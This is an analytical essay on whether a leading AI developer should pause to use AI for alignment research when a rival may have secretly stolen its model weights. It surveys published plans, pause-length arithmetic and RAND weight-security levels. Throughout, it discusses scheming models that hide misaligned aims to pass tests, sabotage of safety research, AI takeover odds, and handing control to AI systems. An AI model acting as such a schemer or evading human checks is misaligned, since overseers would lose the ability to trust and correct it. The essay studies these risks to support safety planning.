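# Pausing to use AI for alignment research when a rival may hold the same model

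## The plan to pause and use AI for alignment research

Several AI safety researchers have proposed that the company with the most capable AI models pause to do alignment research. The company would stop making its models generally more capable for some months and put its resources, including the models themselves, into safety. Versions of the idea have circulated since 2022, mostly among people who think that AI may soon do most AI research. Nearly all versions depend on the company having a lead, because competitors that carry on will eventually overtake a company that stops.

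Suppose a company, the leader, has just trained a model that can do almost all the work of its own researchers. Its closest known competitors seem to trail by six months. That gap is the leader's visible lead, and the leader decides to spend five months of it on a pause. A week before the pause begins, a state project in another country copies the model without anyone at the company noticing. This rival runs the model on its own chips, does little safety work and has no reason to stop. By the end of the pause, the leader has done five months of safety research and its staff still believe they are first, but the rival has used the same model for five months of AI development.

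Such a theft is possible because a trained model is a file of numbers, called the model weights. Producing the file takes months of training on a very large number of chips, but copying it takes far less time and hardware and leaves the original in place. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A developer needs compute, meaning chips and time on them, to train new models, run existing ones and try out ideas. Copying the weights does not give a thief any compute.

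Alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. A misaligned system pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and misalignment is hard to test for. A developer can penalise bad behaviour it notices in training, but the system may learn to behave well only where somebody will notice. Researchers call it scheming when a system hides misaligned aims to pass tests and gain influence later.

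Automated alignment research is alignment research carried out largely by AI systems. It offers a great deal of labour in a short time, but a scheming system could sabotage work that might expose it. Most of the plans end in a handoff, when people let AI systems run further AI development and make most of the related decisions. The pause is meant to make the handoff less dangerous.

Researchers disagree about whether pausing to use AI for alignment research still helps when a rival may hold the same model. Some think a pause is worth taking despite that uncertainty. Others think a lead is worth little until the weights are secure, or that only limits binding on every developer can help.

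### Early versions, 2022 to 2024

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the funder Open Philanthropy, described an early version of the plan in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). He called the exercise a nearcast, meaning that it answers strategic questions by assuming that the key events happen very soon, in a world much like today's. In his scenario, a fictional company called Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year. It has between six months and two years before there is much chance that anyone else deploys such a system.

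Magma trains its models on human feedback across a wide range of tasks, which in practice rewards whatever looks good to a judge. Karnofsky adopts researcher Ajeya Cotra's premise that this kind of training leads by default to systems that would try to overpower humanity, and that a developer could not easily tell. Magma therefore faces what Karnofsky calls action risk, the chance that its own systems cause a catastrophe once it deploys them. If it holds back, it faces inaction risk, the chance that someone else builds the same thing, perhaps with less care.

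Using AI for alignment research appeals to Karnofsky because it addresses both risks at once. Better alignment methods let Magma build stronger systems that are still fairly safe, and Magma can also share the methods with competitors. A big enough success could practically eliminate the action risk and substantially reduce the inaction risk.

AI systems may plausibly be good at alignment research. As models improve, so do the AI systems available to check them. A model that thinks in the same un-humanlike ways as the one it is checking may also spot deceptions that people would miss. But when one model flags another as lying, people have to decide which to believe.

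In his nearcast, Karnofsky wants Magma to spread safe systems through the economy as a defence against unsafe ones, on the condition that Magma's systems, people and resources together are at least as powerful as the less safe systems that others deploy. A rival that stole a copy of Magma's model would immediately put that condition in doubt. Karnofsky also tells Magma to find and close holes in its security, but there he is concerned with one of Magma's own AI systems trying to escape rather than with theft by a rival.

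A year later, OpenAI turned the central idea into a research programme. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run this researcher on vast amounts of compute and use it to align successive generations of more capable systems, up to superintelligence. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from the same month, the host summarised the plan as working out how to build a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher, then using it to solve the rest of the problem.

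To align that first researcher, the team would use AI systems to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. As a final check, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether its methods detected them. OpenAI gave the effort four years and 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. The announcement did not include a pause, and the company would continue building AI while giving safety research a fixed share of its resources.

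The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised compute and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One of them said nobody had ever settled whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but the shortage of compute delayed its more ambitious ideas.

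OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported the company's explanation that it was integrating the work more deeply into its research teams. Kahn's sources were anonymous and disagreed about when the trouble started, but Leike had said publicly that the team was at times "struggling for compute", so the main claim seems reliable.

This is one episode at one company, and I would not want to hang a general law on it.

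It still bears on the later plans, because a pause requires a company to commit far more than a fifth of its compute, at a time when continuing is worth far more to it. OpenAI also has not yet found the answer it sought through superalignment. Fortune (2026) reported that the company acknowledged in a September 2026 blog post that it does not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors.

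### Plans by length of lead, 2025

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research worried that so few detailed plans were public, given that AI might plausibly replace a top researcher at a leading lab by 2027. Josh Clymer offered one in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025). Clymer borrowed the name Magma for a responsible developer whose only objective is to reduce the risk of a takeover by AI systems or by people who control them, even if this requires dangerous actions.

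Clymer advises Magma to scale its models at close to full speed until AI makes its software research about three times faster, and until then to reject any safety measure that would slow it by more than about 5%. Clymer argues that scaling adds little danger while models are weak. As they grow stronger, the danger rises and the benefit of further scaling falls, so at some point beyond the threshold it becomes better to slow down markedly, though Clymer admits that it is hard to say when.

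Most of the safety budget before the threshold goes into preparation, because AI assistance will make later months much more productive than present ones. If AI speeds up safety research tenfold for eight months, it will produce over six years of progress at the old pace in that time. A developer that has not worked out how to get sound research from its models, and how to check it, will waste much of this opportunity. Clymer also wants Magma to warn the world about the risks and to start early on security against the most capable states, since this takes long planning and close work with government agencies.

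After the threshold, Clymer sees three places where Magma might end up:

- It builds AI researchers that can replace its own staff. They must be at least as trustworthy as human developers and the institutions that hold those developers to account, and at least as capable, wisdom included.
- It agrees with its competitors on a long pause. Clymer prefers this outcome if Magma can get it.
- It slows down alone and lets others overtake it, which frees its resources for safety and makes its warnings more credible. Clymer calls this self-destruction.

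Magma's position in the race is perhaps the most important factor in whether it should choose self-destruction. A company in the leading pack has much to gain by staying in the race and more to lose by leaving than one that lags. A mistake about who is ahead would therefore directly affect Magma's decision.

In October of the same year, Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorted the options by how much political will each needs and how much time it makes available for safety. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to reduce the risks from misaligned AI.

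| Plan | Who provides the time | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, out of its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | Nobody; a small team works inside a largely unwilling company | Limited compute for that team |
| E | Nobody | Almost none; the task is to build political will |

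Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, although the estimated risk of an AI takeover rises steeply from Plan A to Plan E. Under Plan C, a single company uses its own lead to pause, which leaves very little room for error about rivals. An error of four months can use up the whole lead, whereas it would hardly matter in a plan that runs for ten years.

### The AI 2040 roadmap

The fullest current version of Plan C is the AI 2040 alignment roadmap, which Greenblatt wrote with Thomas Larsen in 2026 as a supplement to the AI 2040 project. They describe it as a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes than a finished product. They assume a company whose leadership will accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but leans towards continuing. They also assume that competitors will overtake the company within one to twelve months if it stops.

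The plan is Greenblatt and Larsen's view of how to use a small amount of time well. They think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan, and they expect real companies to do something less sensible.

The **preparation** phase has already begun. It ends when AI more than triples an AI company's research labour, or when it can do virtually all of the job that a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Until then, models are too weak to pose a major existential risk directly or to transform safety research.

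In the mitigation phase, models have become capable enough for scheming to be a serious worry and useful enough to speed up the most important safety research. The leader keeps scaling while its models help build deliberately misaligned models for testing, study how training shapes behaviour and strengthen security. Some of this work aims to gain more time, for instance by developing technology to verify international agreements.

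The leader also has to make its models better at research whose quality is hard to check. Greenblatt and Larsen expect this to be an obstacle. Training works best when outputs can be scored reliably, and much alignment research is conceptual work that can't be scored this way. Models can produce philosophy that sounds right but is worthless, and the people grading it may not notice.

Greenblatt and Larsen would, by default, start the pause at the least capable model that could take over the research. Such a model has enough general ability to automate both AI development and the safety work that must accompany it, once the leading company has aligned it and filled some narrow gaps in its skills. Because the threshold depends only on ability, a badly misaligned model can cross it, and the company would use the pause to try to align it.

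The argument for stopping there rather than earlier is that better models do more safety research in each month of a pause, and the leader can study systems closer to the ones it fears. In a hypothetical five-month pause, research at triple speed would yield fifteen months' worth of work, while research at tenfold speed would yield fifty.

Greenblatt and Larsen argue against going further because stronger models would bring more danger without much more progress. People must understand the research before they can rely on it, so the speed at which they understand it would limit progress however clever the models became. The two also argue that once the models at the threshold are trustworthy, those models can manage what follows faster and better than people can, so there is little point in delaying the handoff.

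The case is plausible but imprecise. It depends on the risk of reaching the threshold being tolerable, and nobody knows well where the threshold lies. Larsen's 80% range for how much such a model would speed up AI research and development is 5 to 100 times. Greenblatt and Larsen also list reasons to depart from the default. A leader could stop earlier if it had a long lead or doubted it could contain stronger models. They treat bad security as a separate case. A leader might continue past the threshold if the models' ability limited the research more than human understanding did, or if it had a method that reliably ruled out scheming at higher capability levels.

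This model can by definition automate AI development, so pausing here means the leader stops advancing just when the model's weights have become most useful to anyone trying to catch up.

During the pause, the leader tries to make trusting its models something like an ordinary engineering problem. It needs tests that show how a model will behave after testing. Above all, it must rule out scheming, because a schemer would behave well on the tests and differently afterwards. Researchers cannot easily study schemers they have not caught, so they study models built or trained to scheme, along with looser analogies, and hope that the remedies carry over. Once the leader has ruled out scheming, it can build tests of a model's judgement and willingness to accept correction. It trains on some of these tests and holds others back to see whether the improvement is general.

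The models can still be imperfect at the end of the pause, as long as they are aligned, wise and competent enough to build successors that are better in all three respects, and those successors can do the same.

To decide how long the pause should last, Greenblatt and Larsen weigh the safety that another month would add against the risk that a competitor overtakes the leader during that month. The leader should pause for longer if there are signs of scheming, and for less time if there are signs of a close competitor. It should use most of its lead but keep some back, because the AI systems will also need time to build their successors carefully.

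After the handoff, the AI systems build their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. Greenblatt and Larsen want the handoff to be a deliberate, planned event, but they suspect that companies will drift into it by continuing to scale until their staff can no longer follow what the models are doing.

The leader still has competitors to deal with, and much depends on how much extra time and compute it takes to build an aligned system instead of a careless one, and how much performance is lost. If these burdens are small, the leader can give its methods away and competitors will probably use them. If they are large, competitors in a hurry will decline, and the leader's systems must stay ahead of them, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. A leader that has used up its whole lead by this stage is in trouble even if the safety research went well.

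### The lead that the plans take for granted

The planners put the leader's gap over the next developer at six months to two years for Magma, two to nine months in Plan C, and one to twelve months in the roadmap. They treat this gap as real and as something the leader roughly knows. But a pause draws on the usable lead, which is the longest pause the leader can take and still finish first, given what all its rivals actually hold. The leader cannot observe the usable lead directly. It estimates the visible lead from competitors' released models and whatever else it can learn about them, then plans as if the two were about the same. They can differ even for ordinary reasons, such as a competitor keeping its best model private.

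If a rival secretly steals the leader's weights and runs the copy, it has a model as good as the leader's. The usable lead may then fall to nothing while the visible lead stays at six months. The leader sees no sign of the theft, because its weights are still on its servers and the rival's public models look as weak as before. A rival that benefits from secrecy has good reason not to release the stolen model. The roadmap advises shortening the pause when a competitor draws close, but this does not help if the leader has no evidence that one has. The leader continues to use its model for safety research while the rival uses the same model to build a better one, and it may learn of the theft only when that better model appears.

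## The case for pausing even if the model may have been stolen

The people who make this case do not assume that the weights are safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2040, argued for a slowdown in a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, while assuming that Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated every US AI company. Greenblatt and Larsen plan for bad security in their roadmap and treat it as a reason to slow down earlier. The arguments for pausing anyway are fairly independent of each other, and some hold up better than others if the model has been stolen without anyone knowing.

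### The leader's own next system

If the leader decides that pausing is too risky, it goes straight on to training a stronger model, which may be misaligned whether or not anyone has copied its predecessor. By racing, the leader accepts the known danger of misalignment to avoid the danger from a theft that it only suspects.

How bad a trade this is depends on the size of the two risks. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2040, gives some illustrative figures. In its example, going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task takes a year and a half, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. That chance might fall to around 40% if the US government held its companies to risk limits and they still stayed ahead of China.

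Suppose that, because of a theft, the leader would lose to the rival by pausing. A rival as careless as a racing leader would run about the same 75% risk of takeover, so racing to beat it would not reduce that risk. Even if the rival's victory made takeover certain and a racing leader were sure to win, pausing would be safer unless it carried more than about a 58% chance of losing to the rival.

These percentages are guesses, and they apply to all of a country's companies under regulation. One company pausing alone would probably gain less. Someone who puts the danger from a hurried system at 5% would also see less reason to pause and would care more about who ends up in charge.

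Racing also brings the danger forward. If the leader hands its data centres to a scheming system next month, it will be too late for events that might have helped over the following six months, such as a government stepping in or the rival having a setback.

But a pause only lowers the risk from the leader's system. The rival's system remains as dangerous as before, and a takeover by either one would be a catastrophe for everybody. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Julian Stastny acknowledge that outside threats can sometimes justify advancing beyond the point where a developer is confident in its models' alignment. It might be critical, for example, for the leader to become capable enough to slow others down. By that reasoning, if theft is likely enough, the danger from the rival's system could outweigh the danger from the leader's own.

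The option Clymer calls self-destruction does not require a lead. Greenblatt and Larsen find it quite plausible that letting others overtake will look obviously right in hindsight. But they also think chief executives would probably refuse, and that competitors might not use the safety methods the leader offered them.

### Matching the pace of a rival that depends on leaks

AI 2040 mostly treats China as the rival. Kokotajlo calls much of Chinese AI progress "parasitic" on American progress. He says Chinese companies copy what US companies visibly do, such as investing heavily in coding agents, and benefit from leaks of secret ideas and algorithms, some perhaps obtained through spying. They also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He concludes that the most effective way to slow Chinese AI is for the US to slow down by itself.

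Greenblatt and Larsen apply this to a leader with bad security. They imagine US companies that coordinate well with each other but protect their weights and algorithms badly, while China's own research is so slow that most of its progress comes from leaks. In that situation they call an early slowdown "basically free". The companies would give up a lead they could not have kept, because China would get each new model soon after they did.

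They suggest that the US companies might then advance only as fast as China would by default. To see how this works, suppose that the companies could reach the roadmap's handoff threshold in six months at full speed. China steals each new model within weeks, but would need eighteen months to cover the same ground unaided. If the companies race, both sides arrive in about six months. If they match China's pace, they proceed as follows:

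1. They estimate how fast China would advance without any further leaks. In this example, it would need eighteen months.
2. They slow their work on general capabilities to that speed. Going faster would only give China better models to steal, while going slower would let China overtake them through its own research.
3. They move the compute and staff this frees into safety and security, and now have eighteen months for that work before the threshold.
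4. At the threshold, they either hand off or first pause to use up whatever lead they have by then.

The companies might never come to a full stop under this scheme, though they would still be advancing much more slowly than they could.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China in capabilities by about four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. If both estimates are right, a US halt would slow Chinese progress to between a third and two-thirds of its present speed.

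The essay *America First* is sympathetic to a slowdown by the US alone, but calls the case for it speculation. Chinese labs have pioneered several techniques that are now central to American models, and nobody has a good measure of how much of any Chinese release derives from US models. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan described how Chinese companies have used algorithmic and engineering advances to make up for their shortage of chips. They would keep those skills if the US slowed down. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, lists disrupting Chinese distillation among the steps that would preserve the American lead.

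Estimates of the gap also vary, partly because people measure different things. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) described Chinese models as performing almost on par with American ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the US has a tenfold advantage in compute, worth one to two years. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese lab Z.ai, predicted in June 2026 that China would match Anthropic's Mythos model by the end of the year.

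Hidden theft makes the estimate in the first step much less accurate. The US companies can see the rival's released models, but they cannot tell how much of the models' quality comes from the rival's own research and how much from distillation or theft.

A rival that has stolen a model able to automate AI research can use it to speed up its own research. How fast the rival advances without further leaks then depends on what the stolen copy can do with the rival's chips, and the rival's past progress is a poor guide to that. If the US companies keep matching the rival's old pace, they will be going too slowly without knowing it. The AI Futures Project proposes that the US speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent, but the US would not know to do so if the Chinese project were secret.

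Pace-matching is therefore most convincing while models are too weak to do research alone and the rival needs a steady supply of new ones. The argument is weakest when models can first do research alone, because the rival may then need only one stolen copy.

*America First* also suggests that US companies could slow the release of new capabilities while continuing to advance internally. This would hinder distillation, which depends on seeing a model's outputs, but would not stop a thief who can access the internal models.

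The advice for bad security also conflicts with the roadmap's default of saving the lead for the threshold. The AI Futures Project also prefers to slow down late, but grants that spending more time at lower capability levels might be good if protection against theft and distillation is weak. A leader that does not know how good its security is has to choose between slowing down early and slowing down late without knowing which advice applies.

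Improving security is a better reason to slow down early, since it does not require estimating how fast the rival is. US companies are far from being able to keep out state hackers, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could have it right after they do. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down while working hard to improve security might give the US a larger lead when it reaches superhuman AI than racing would. This can work only if the theft that matters has not happened yet.

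### Handing off early to a weaker model

Greenblatt wants the leader to hand off without long delays to models only a little above the minimum capability needed. In 2026, one reader of Greenblatt's work reduced the argument to a diagram of the choices a company faces in Plan C. The company must divide its lead between scaling, testing and deployment, and decide how closely people should check the models' work after deployment.

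| If the company does more | It gains | It gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Models that are better at strategy and research | Time for testing and deployment; stronger models are also better at scheming and may be likelier to scheme |
| Testing and retraining | A lower chance that the models are scheming | Time for the models to deal with the rival |
| Human checking during deployment | Protection if the models do turn out to be schemers | Speed, because the models must wait for people to understand their work |

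The case for an early handoff starts with the amount of work required. If the rival is three months from a runaway advance, and dealing with it safely requires research that would take people 25 to 125 years, the models would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people. They might manage this by thinking 50 times as fast and working in far greater numbers.

People could not check that much work in time, because checking difficult conceptual research is roughly as hard as doing it. With good tools, supervised models might speed the work up tenfold, but not a hundredfold. The company would therefore have to trust the models with most decisions and would have little protection if they were scheming. Weaker models are safer to trust because they are less able to fool the people testing them.

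The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the ratio is between 100 and 500, which nobody has derived from evidence. If the ratio were ten, people might be able to supervise the work, and the case for an early handoff would be much weaker.

A stronger model would do the work faster, perhaps 500 times as fast as people rather than 20 times. Greenblatt and Stastny reply in the Redwood Research essay that people would still need at least a few months to make the handoff safe.

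Delay can also force the company to keep scaling. If it waits too long before deploying its models, they may no longer be able to deal with the rival in the time left. The company must then train stronger models, which uses up more of its lead. Those models have less time to do the work, so the company may have to scale again. Each round also produces models that are harder to test and leaves less time to test them.

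The risk of theft gives the leader another reason not to build a stronger model than it needs, because a stolen model that is better at AI research and hacking would shorten the lead more. Greenblatt and Stastny agree that a weaker model would do less harm if stolen, but they do not put much weight on this. They expect that theft could already do very great harm by the time a model is capable enough for a handoff, and they think the company should have robust defences in place by then.

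A leader that suspects its model has already been stolen may have a much shorter usable lead than its visible one, so it should leave the models more time to act after the handoff. It can do this only by spending less time on testing, which makes it more likely to hand control to schemers. Fear of theft is therefore a reason to stop scaling early, but also a reason to keep the pause that follows short. If the theft is hidden, the leader may also plan its tests around months it does not have, and find this out too late to avoid scaling again.

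How much time the models would need afterwards is uncertain. Greenblatt and Stastny tentatively estimate that, with a good start, the models would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. A hidden theft could remove even that lead, and the models would then have to gain time in some other way.

### Using AI work to gain time

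The leader can use part of the pause to make it possible for others to slow down too. In the roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen want AI systems to help persuade governments that the risks are real, for instance by demonstrating them. They also want these systems to make a joint slowdown less burdensome and easier to verify.

The verification work includes better mechanisms built into chips and better ways to prove what a data centre has computed. AI inspectors could examine a site in detail but report only whether its owner was complying, which would protect the owner's other secrets. AI could also help search for covert projects.

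AI systems may be better suited to building monitoring devices than to alignment research, because success is easier to check. One team can build a device while another tries to defeat it.

Verification also addresses hidden theft more directly than the other arguments do, because inspectors could check what a rival was doing with its chips without knowing whether it had stolen a model. A rival can hide a stolen file far more easily than the chips needed to use it. According to 80,000 Hours, about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and the initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

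Governments could start on much of this before any pause. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Nick Marsh recommends that the US set up a registry of where advanced AI chips are and who owns them. Marsh also wants the US to develop equipment that would let existing data centres run models from an approved list but not train new ones. With such equipment, two countries could agree to stop training without switching off the services their companies sell. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends using the government's AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures together.

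A pause of a few months may be too short for work that starts only when the pause does. AI systems might design the equipment quickly, but Marsh expects that installing it and auditing the sites would take a few thousand vetted people. Waiting also makes an agreement harder to verify, because the world accumulates more chips and China makes more of its own. Kokotajlo adds that chip smuggling could leave the Chinese government unable to account for all the chips in the country, even if it wanted a deal.

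The rival also has to want an agreement. Kokotajlo says China might want one because its government could start to fear losing control of AI, or could realise that it won't catch up. The second reason is weaker if China has secretly stolen the leader's model, because it may then think it is about to win. The first reason still applies, and the leader could strengthen it by sharing any evidence of misalignment it finds during the pause.

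AI systems could also gain time by more aggressive means. Greenblatt and Stastny mention sabotage of foreign adversaries, and the roadmap includes military and cyber work. Greenblatt and Larsen caution that AI systems may not become very useful for these purposes until well after they start to transform research. Marsh thinks sabotage would gain much less time than a deal and could plausibly lead to a third world war.

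### How much the plan's supporters expect from it

The leader might not be safe even if it pauses. Greenblatt and Larsen think misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, and that the leader would sometimes have to proceed at substantial risk because the risk from others was higher. Greenblatt puts the chance of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with Plan C in between.

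Greenblatt and Stastny write that deferring to AI systems in a rush "poses huge risks" and that gaining more time would be much better. Marsh, who worked closely with the AI Futures Project, goes further and writes that "handoff probably leads to AI takeover". This conflicts less with the 90% estimate than it seems to, because Greenblatt and Stastny assumed that the first models were already good enough to trust. A few months may not be enough to produce such models. Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, that it will probably take more than a year, and that people will not solve it in time on the current course.

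The planners worry about research that people cannot easily check, even when they assume much more time than Plan C allows. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its writers conceded that it may be very hard to make AI systems good enough at philosophy for a handoff, and that this may not happen by default. The same writer wished the team had thought about the problem more carefully.

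## The case that a lead is worth little without secure weights

Some people argue that the leader should secure its weights before it plans a pause, because it has no real lead to use if a rival can copy its best model. Those who would pause despite the risk of theft treat bad security as one problem among several.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He distinguished the weights from what he called algorithmic secrets, the techniques that companies use to build their models. At the time, he thought the secrets needed protection more urgently, because China could do little with the weights of a model like GPT-4. He expected this to change once a model could do AI research by itself.

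His greatest fear was that China would steal such a model just before the leader began using it to speed up research. Even if China had been far behind, it could then automate its research too, and the American lead would vanish. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, China steals the leading US company's model in early 2027.

Aschenbrenner thought China might then hurry towards superintelligence and skip the safety precautions that a responsible American project would take, since even a few months' lead could bring a decisive military advantage. The US would have to race too or accept Chinese dominance. It might still finish first, but it would have lost the time it needed for safety.

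He therefore cared about the size of the lead as well as who held it. A lead of one to two years would give the US a reasonable margin, and it could, for example, spend an extra six months on alignment research. A lead of one to two months would leave "no room at all to get safety right".

Plan C, like most current plans for a pause, assumes a lead between these two. Aschenbrenner did not say what to do with a six-month lead, but his extra half-year of alignment research would use up all of it even if nobody had stolen the weights.

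Security against the most capable states takes years to build because it requires new hardware and differently designed data centres. A leader that starts late will reach the critical model before its defences are ready. It can keep developing AI, in which case China gets whatever the leader builds, or it can wait until its security is ready and perhaps lose its lead. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to start early to avoid this choice.

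Aschenbrenner predicted that US companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. Nobody has shown publicly that this happened. He also expected that if American companies kept their secrets, they would be years ahead, and China would run short of useful training data and stall. China did not stall. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) credits him with foreseeing models that reason at length before answering, and lists DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, among the examples. Chinese researchers may have had help from leaks, or they may have worked out the methods themselves. In the second case, better security would have given the US less extra time than he hoped.

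He also feared that China would build data centres faster than the US, and so might win with models that were only equal. The US has so far kept its advantage in compute. His description of companies barely able to keep out amateur hackers is also out of date. Neither point affects his main argument, which is about a theft that may still happen.

### How much security would be enough

The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 experts for a report on securing model weights. It set out five levels of security, each of which includes the protections of the levels below it.

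| Level | Attackers that a company at this level can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and people who attack many targets at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups, in most of their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations |

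In 2024 RAND judged level 5 "currently not possible". Companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it, and some of the work could take years. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the upper ones. Some thought the measures listed for level 3 would keep everybody out, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

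Greenblatt wants level 5 in place by the time AI makes the labour that goes into AI software research ten times faster. Under Greenblatt's working definition, a company is secure enough if a Chinese effort to steal the weights, ranking among China's top three hacking operations of the year, would have an 80–90% chance of failing over two years. The attacker might spend up to $1 billion and have the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people. Soon afterwards, Greenblatt would want the same protection for algorithmic secrets, and against intruders who run the model on the company's own chips. Level 5 might quickly become too weak.

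The roadmap would pause at a model whose effect on AI research is probably more than tenfold, since most of Larsen's range for that effect is higher. So by Greenblatt's standard, the leader needs level 5 before the pause starts.

Even that standard allows a 10–20% chance of theft over two years. If the risk is steady, the chance of theft during a five-month pause would be about 2–5%. If security were so weak that a thief had an 80% chance over two years, the chance during the same pause would be nearly 30%. Both estimates for the pause count only thefts during those five months, by a single attacker.

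### What a pause does to exposure

A pause may make the risk of theft higher than a steady rate implies. The leader's best model stays the same for months, at the level of ability a thief most wants, and the thief may well know it is there. A thief who fails in the first month can succeed in the fourth and still get the leader's best model.

The leader will also be using the model heavily. Aschenbrenner expected companies to run automated researchers on the large clusters of chips that serve their models, and worried that they would guard these clusters less well than the ones used for training, although both hold the weights. Alignment research adds to the risk of theft because it requires unusually deep access. Researchers retrain the model, study its internals and, under the roadmap, build deliberately misaligned versions of it. This work tends to create more copies of the model and give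 more people access to them, which makes the weights harder to secure.

Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND report, gave an example in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights in full, and the company is 98% sure that each of them won't leak them. The chance that nobody leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With ten such employees, it would be about 82%. These figures assume that employees act independently, and the 98% is Nevo's illustration. But the risk grows with the number of people who have access, which is why some of RAND's experts wanted to cut that number to the low tens, though others called this unnecessary or unworkable. As a partial solution, RAND suggests letting researchers use the weights through restricted interfaces that make copying difficult.

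A leader that races also has a model capable of AI research and uses it heavily, so a thief may be about as likely to steal such a model over the same five months. But the stolen copy is more useful to the thief if the leader pauses, because it will still match the leader's best model when the pause ends. A leader that races will have built a better model by then, and the thief must steal again to keep up.

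A pause can make the weights easier to secure, because a leader that has stopped competing for customers could keep its strongest model off the market and run it at a few isolated sites. RAND's level 5 design isolates the weights completely except where a company needs them to serve users. The company would lose revenue and some convenience, a smaller sacrifice than the pause itself.

### Security work and safety research in the same months

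Strict security slows research, which during a pause means safety research. Aschenbrenner gave the example of measures that slow a company by 10%. He thought the United States should gladly accept this, because it would keep 90% of its progress as an advantage over China instead of having all of it stolen. The tradeoff looks worse for an individual company, which may fall behind domestic competitors with less strict security.

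In a five-month pause, a 10% slowdown would mean losing half a month of safety research. That loss is worth accepting if it prevents a theft that would wipe out the whole lead. But 10% is only an example, and the highest security levels would probably slow research more. RAND expects level 4 to reduce productivity significantly more than the levels below it. Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but admitted that this was not a careful estimate. If a third of the leader's effort during the pause went into security, five months would yield a little over three months of safety research.

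Money may not be enough, either. Ladish read RAND's interim findings as implying that some of the necessary research could take as long as five years. AI systems might shorten this a good deal, and under the roadmap they would start working on security well before the pause. But setting up guarded facilities and vetting staff would still take time. Aschenbrenner argued that a company forced to adopt extreme security measures all at once will lose much more research time than one that adds them gradually. That makes the start of a pause a bad time to begin, since the leader then has the fewest months to spare and its researchers need the most access.

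### Where security stands in late 2026

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3, according to Faisal's summary of the article, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). In early 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading companies were between levels 2 and 3. Neither estimate comes from a published audit, but if both are roughly right, the companies have moved up less than one level in nearly three years and are still two levels short of Greenblatt's standard.

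In May 2025 Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. In 2026 the company rewrote its safety policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that an earlier version committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of these commitments, including high RAND security levels, make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

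In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz approves of other parts of the new policy. It requires protection against insiders, and it recommends that the industry aim for level 4 and guard against insiders, including the chief executive. But a recommendation to the industry is weaker than a commitment. Anthropic reasons the same way as Aschenbrenner's company, which would rather not bear the 10% alone.

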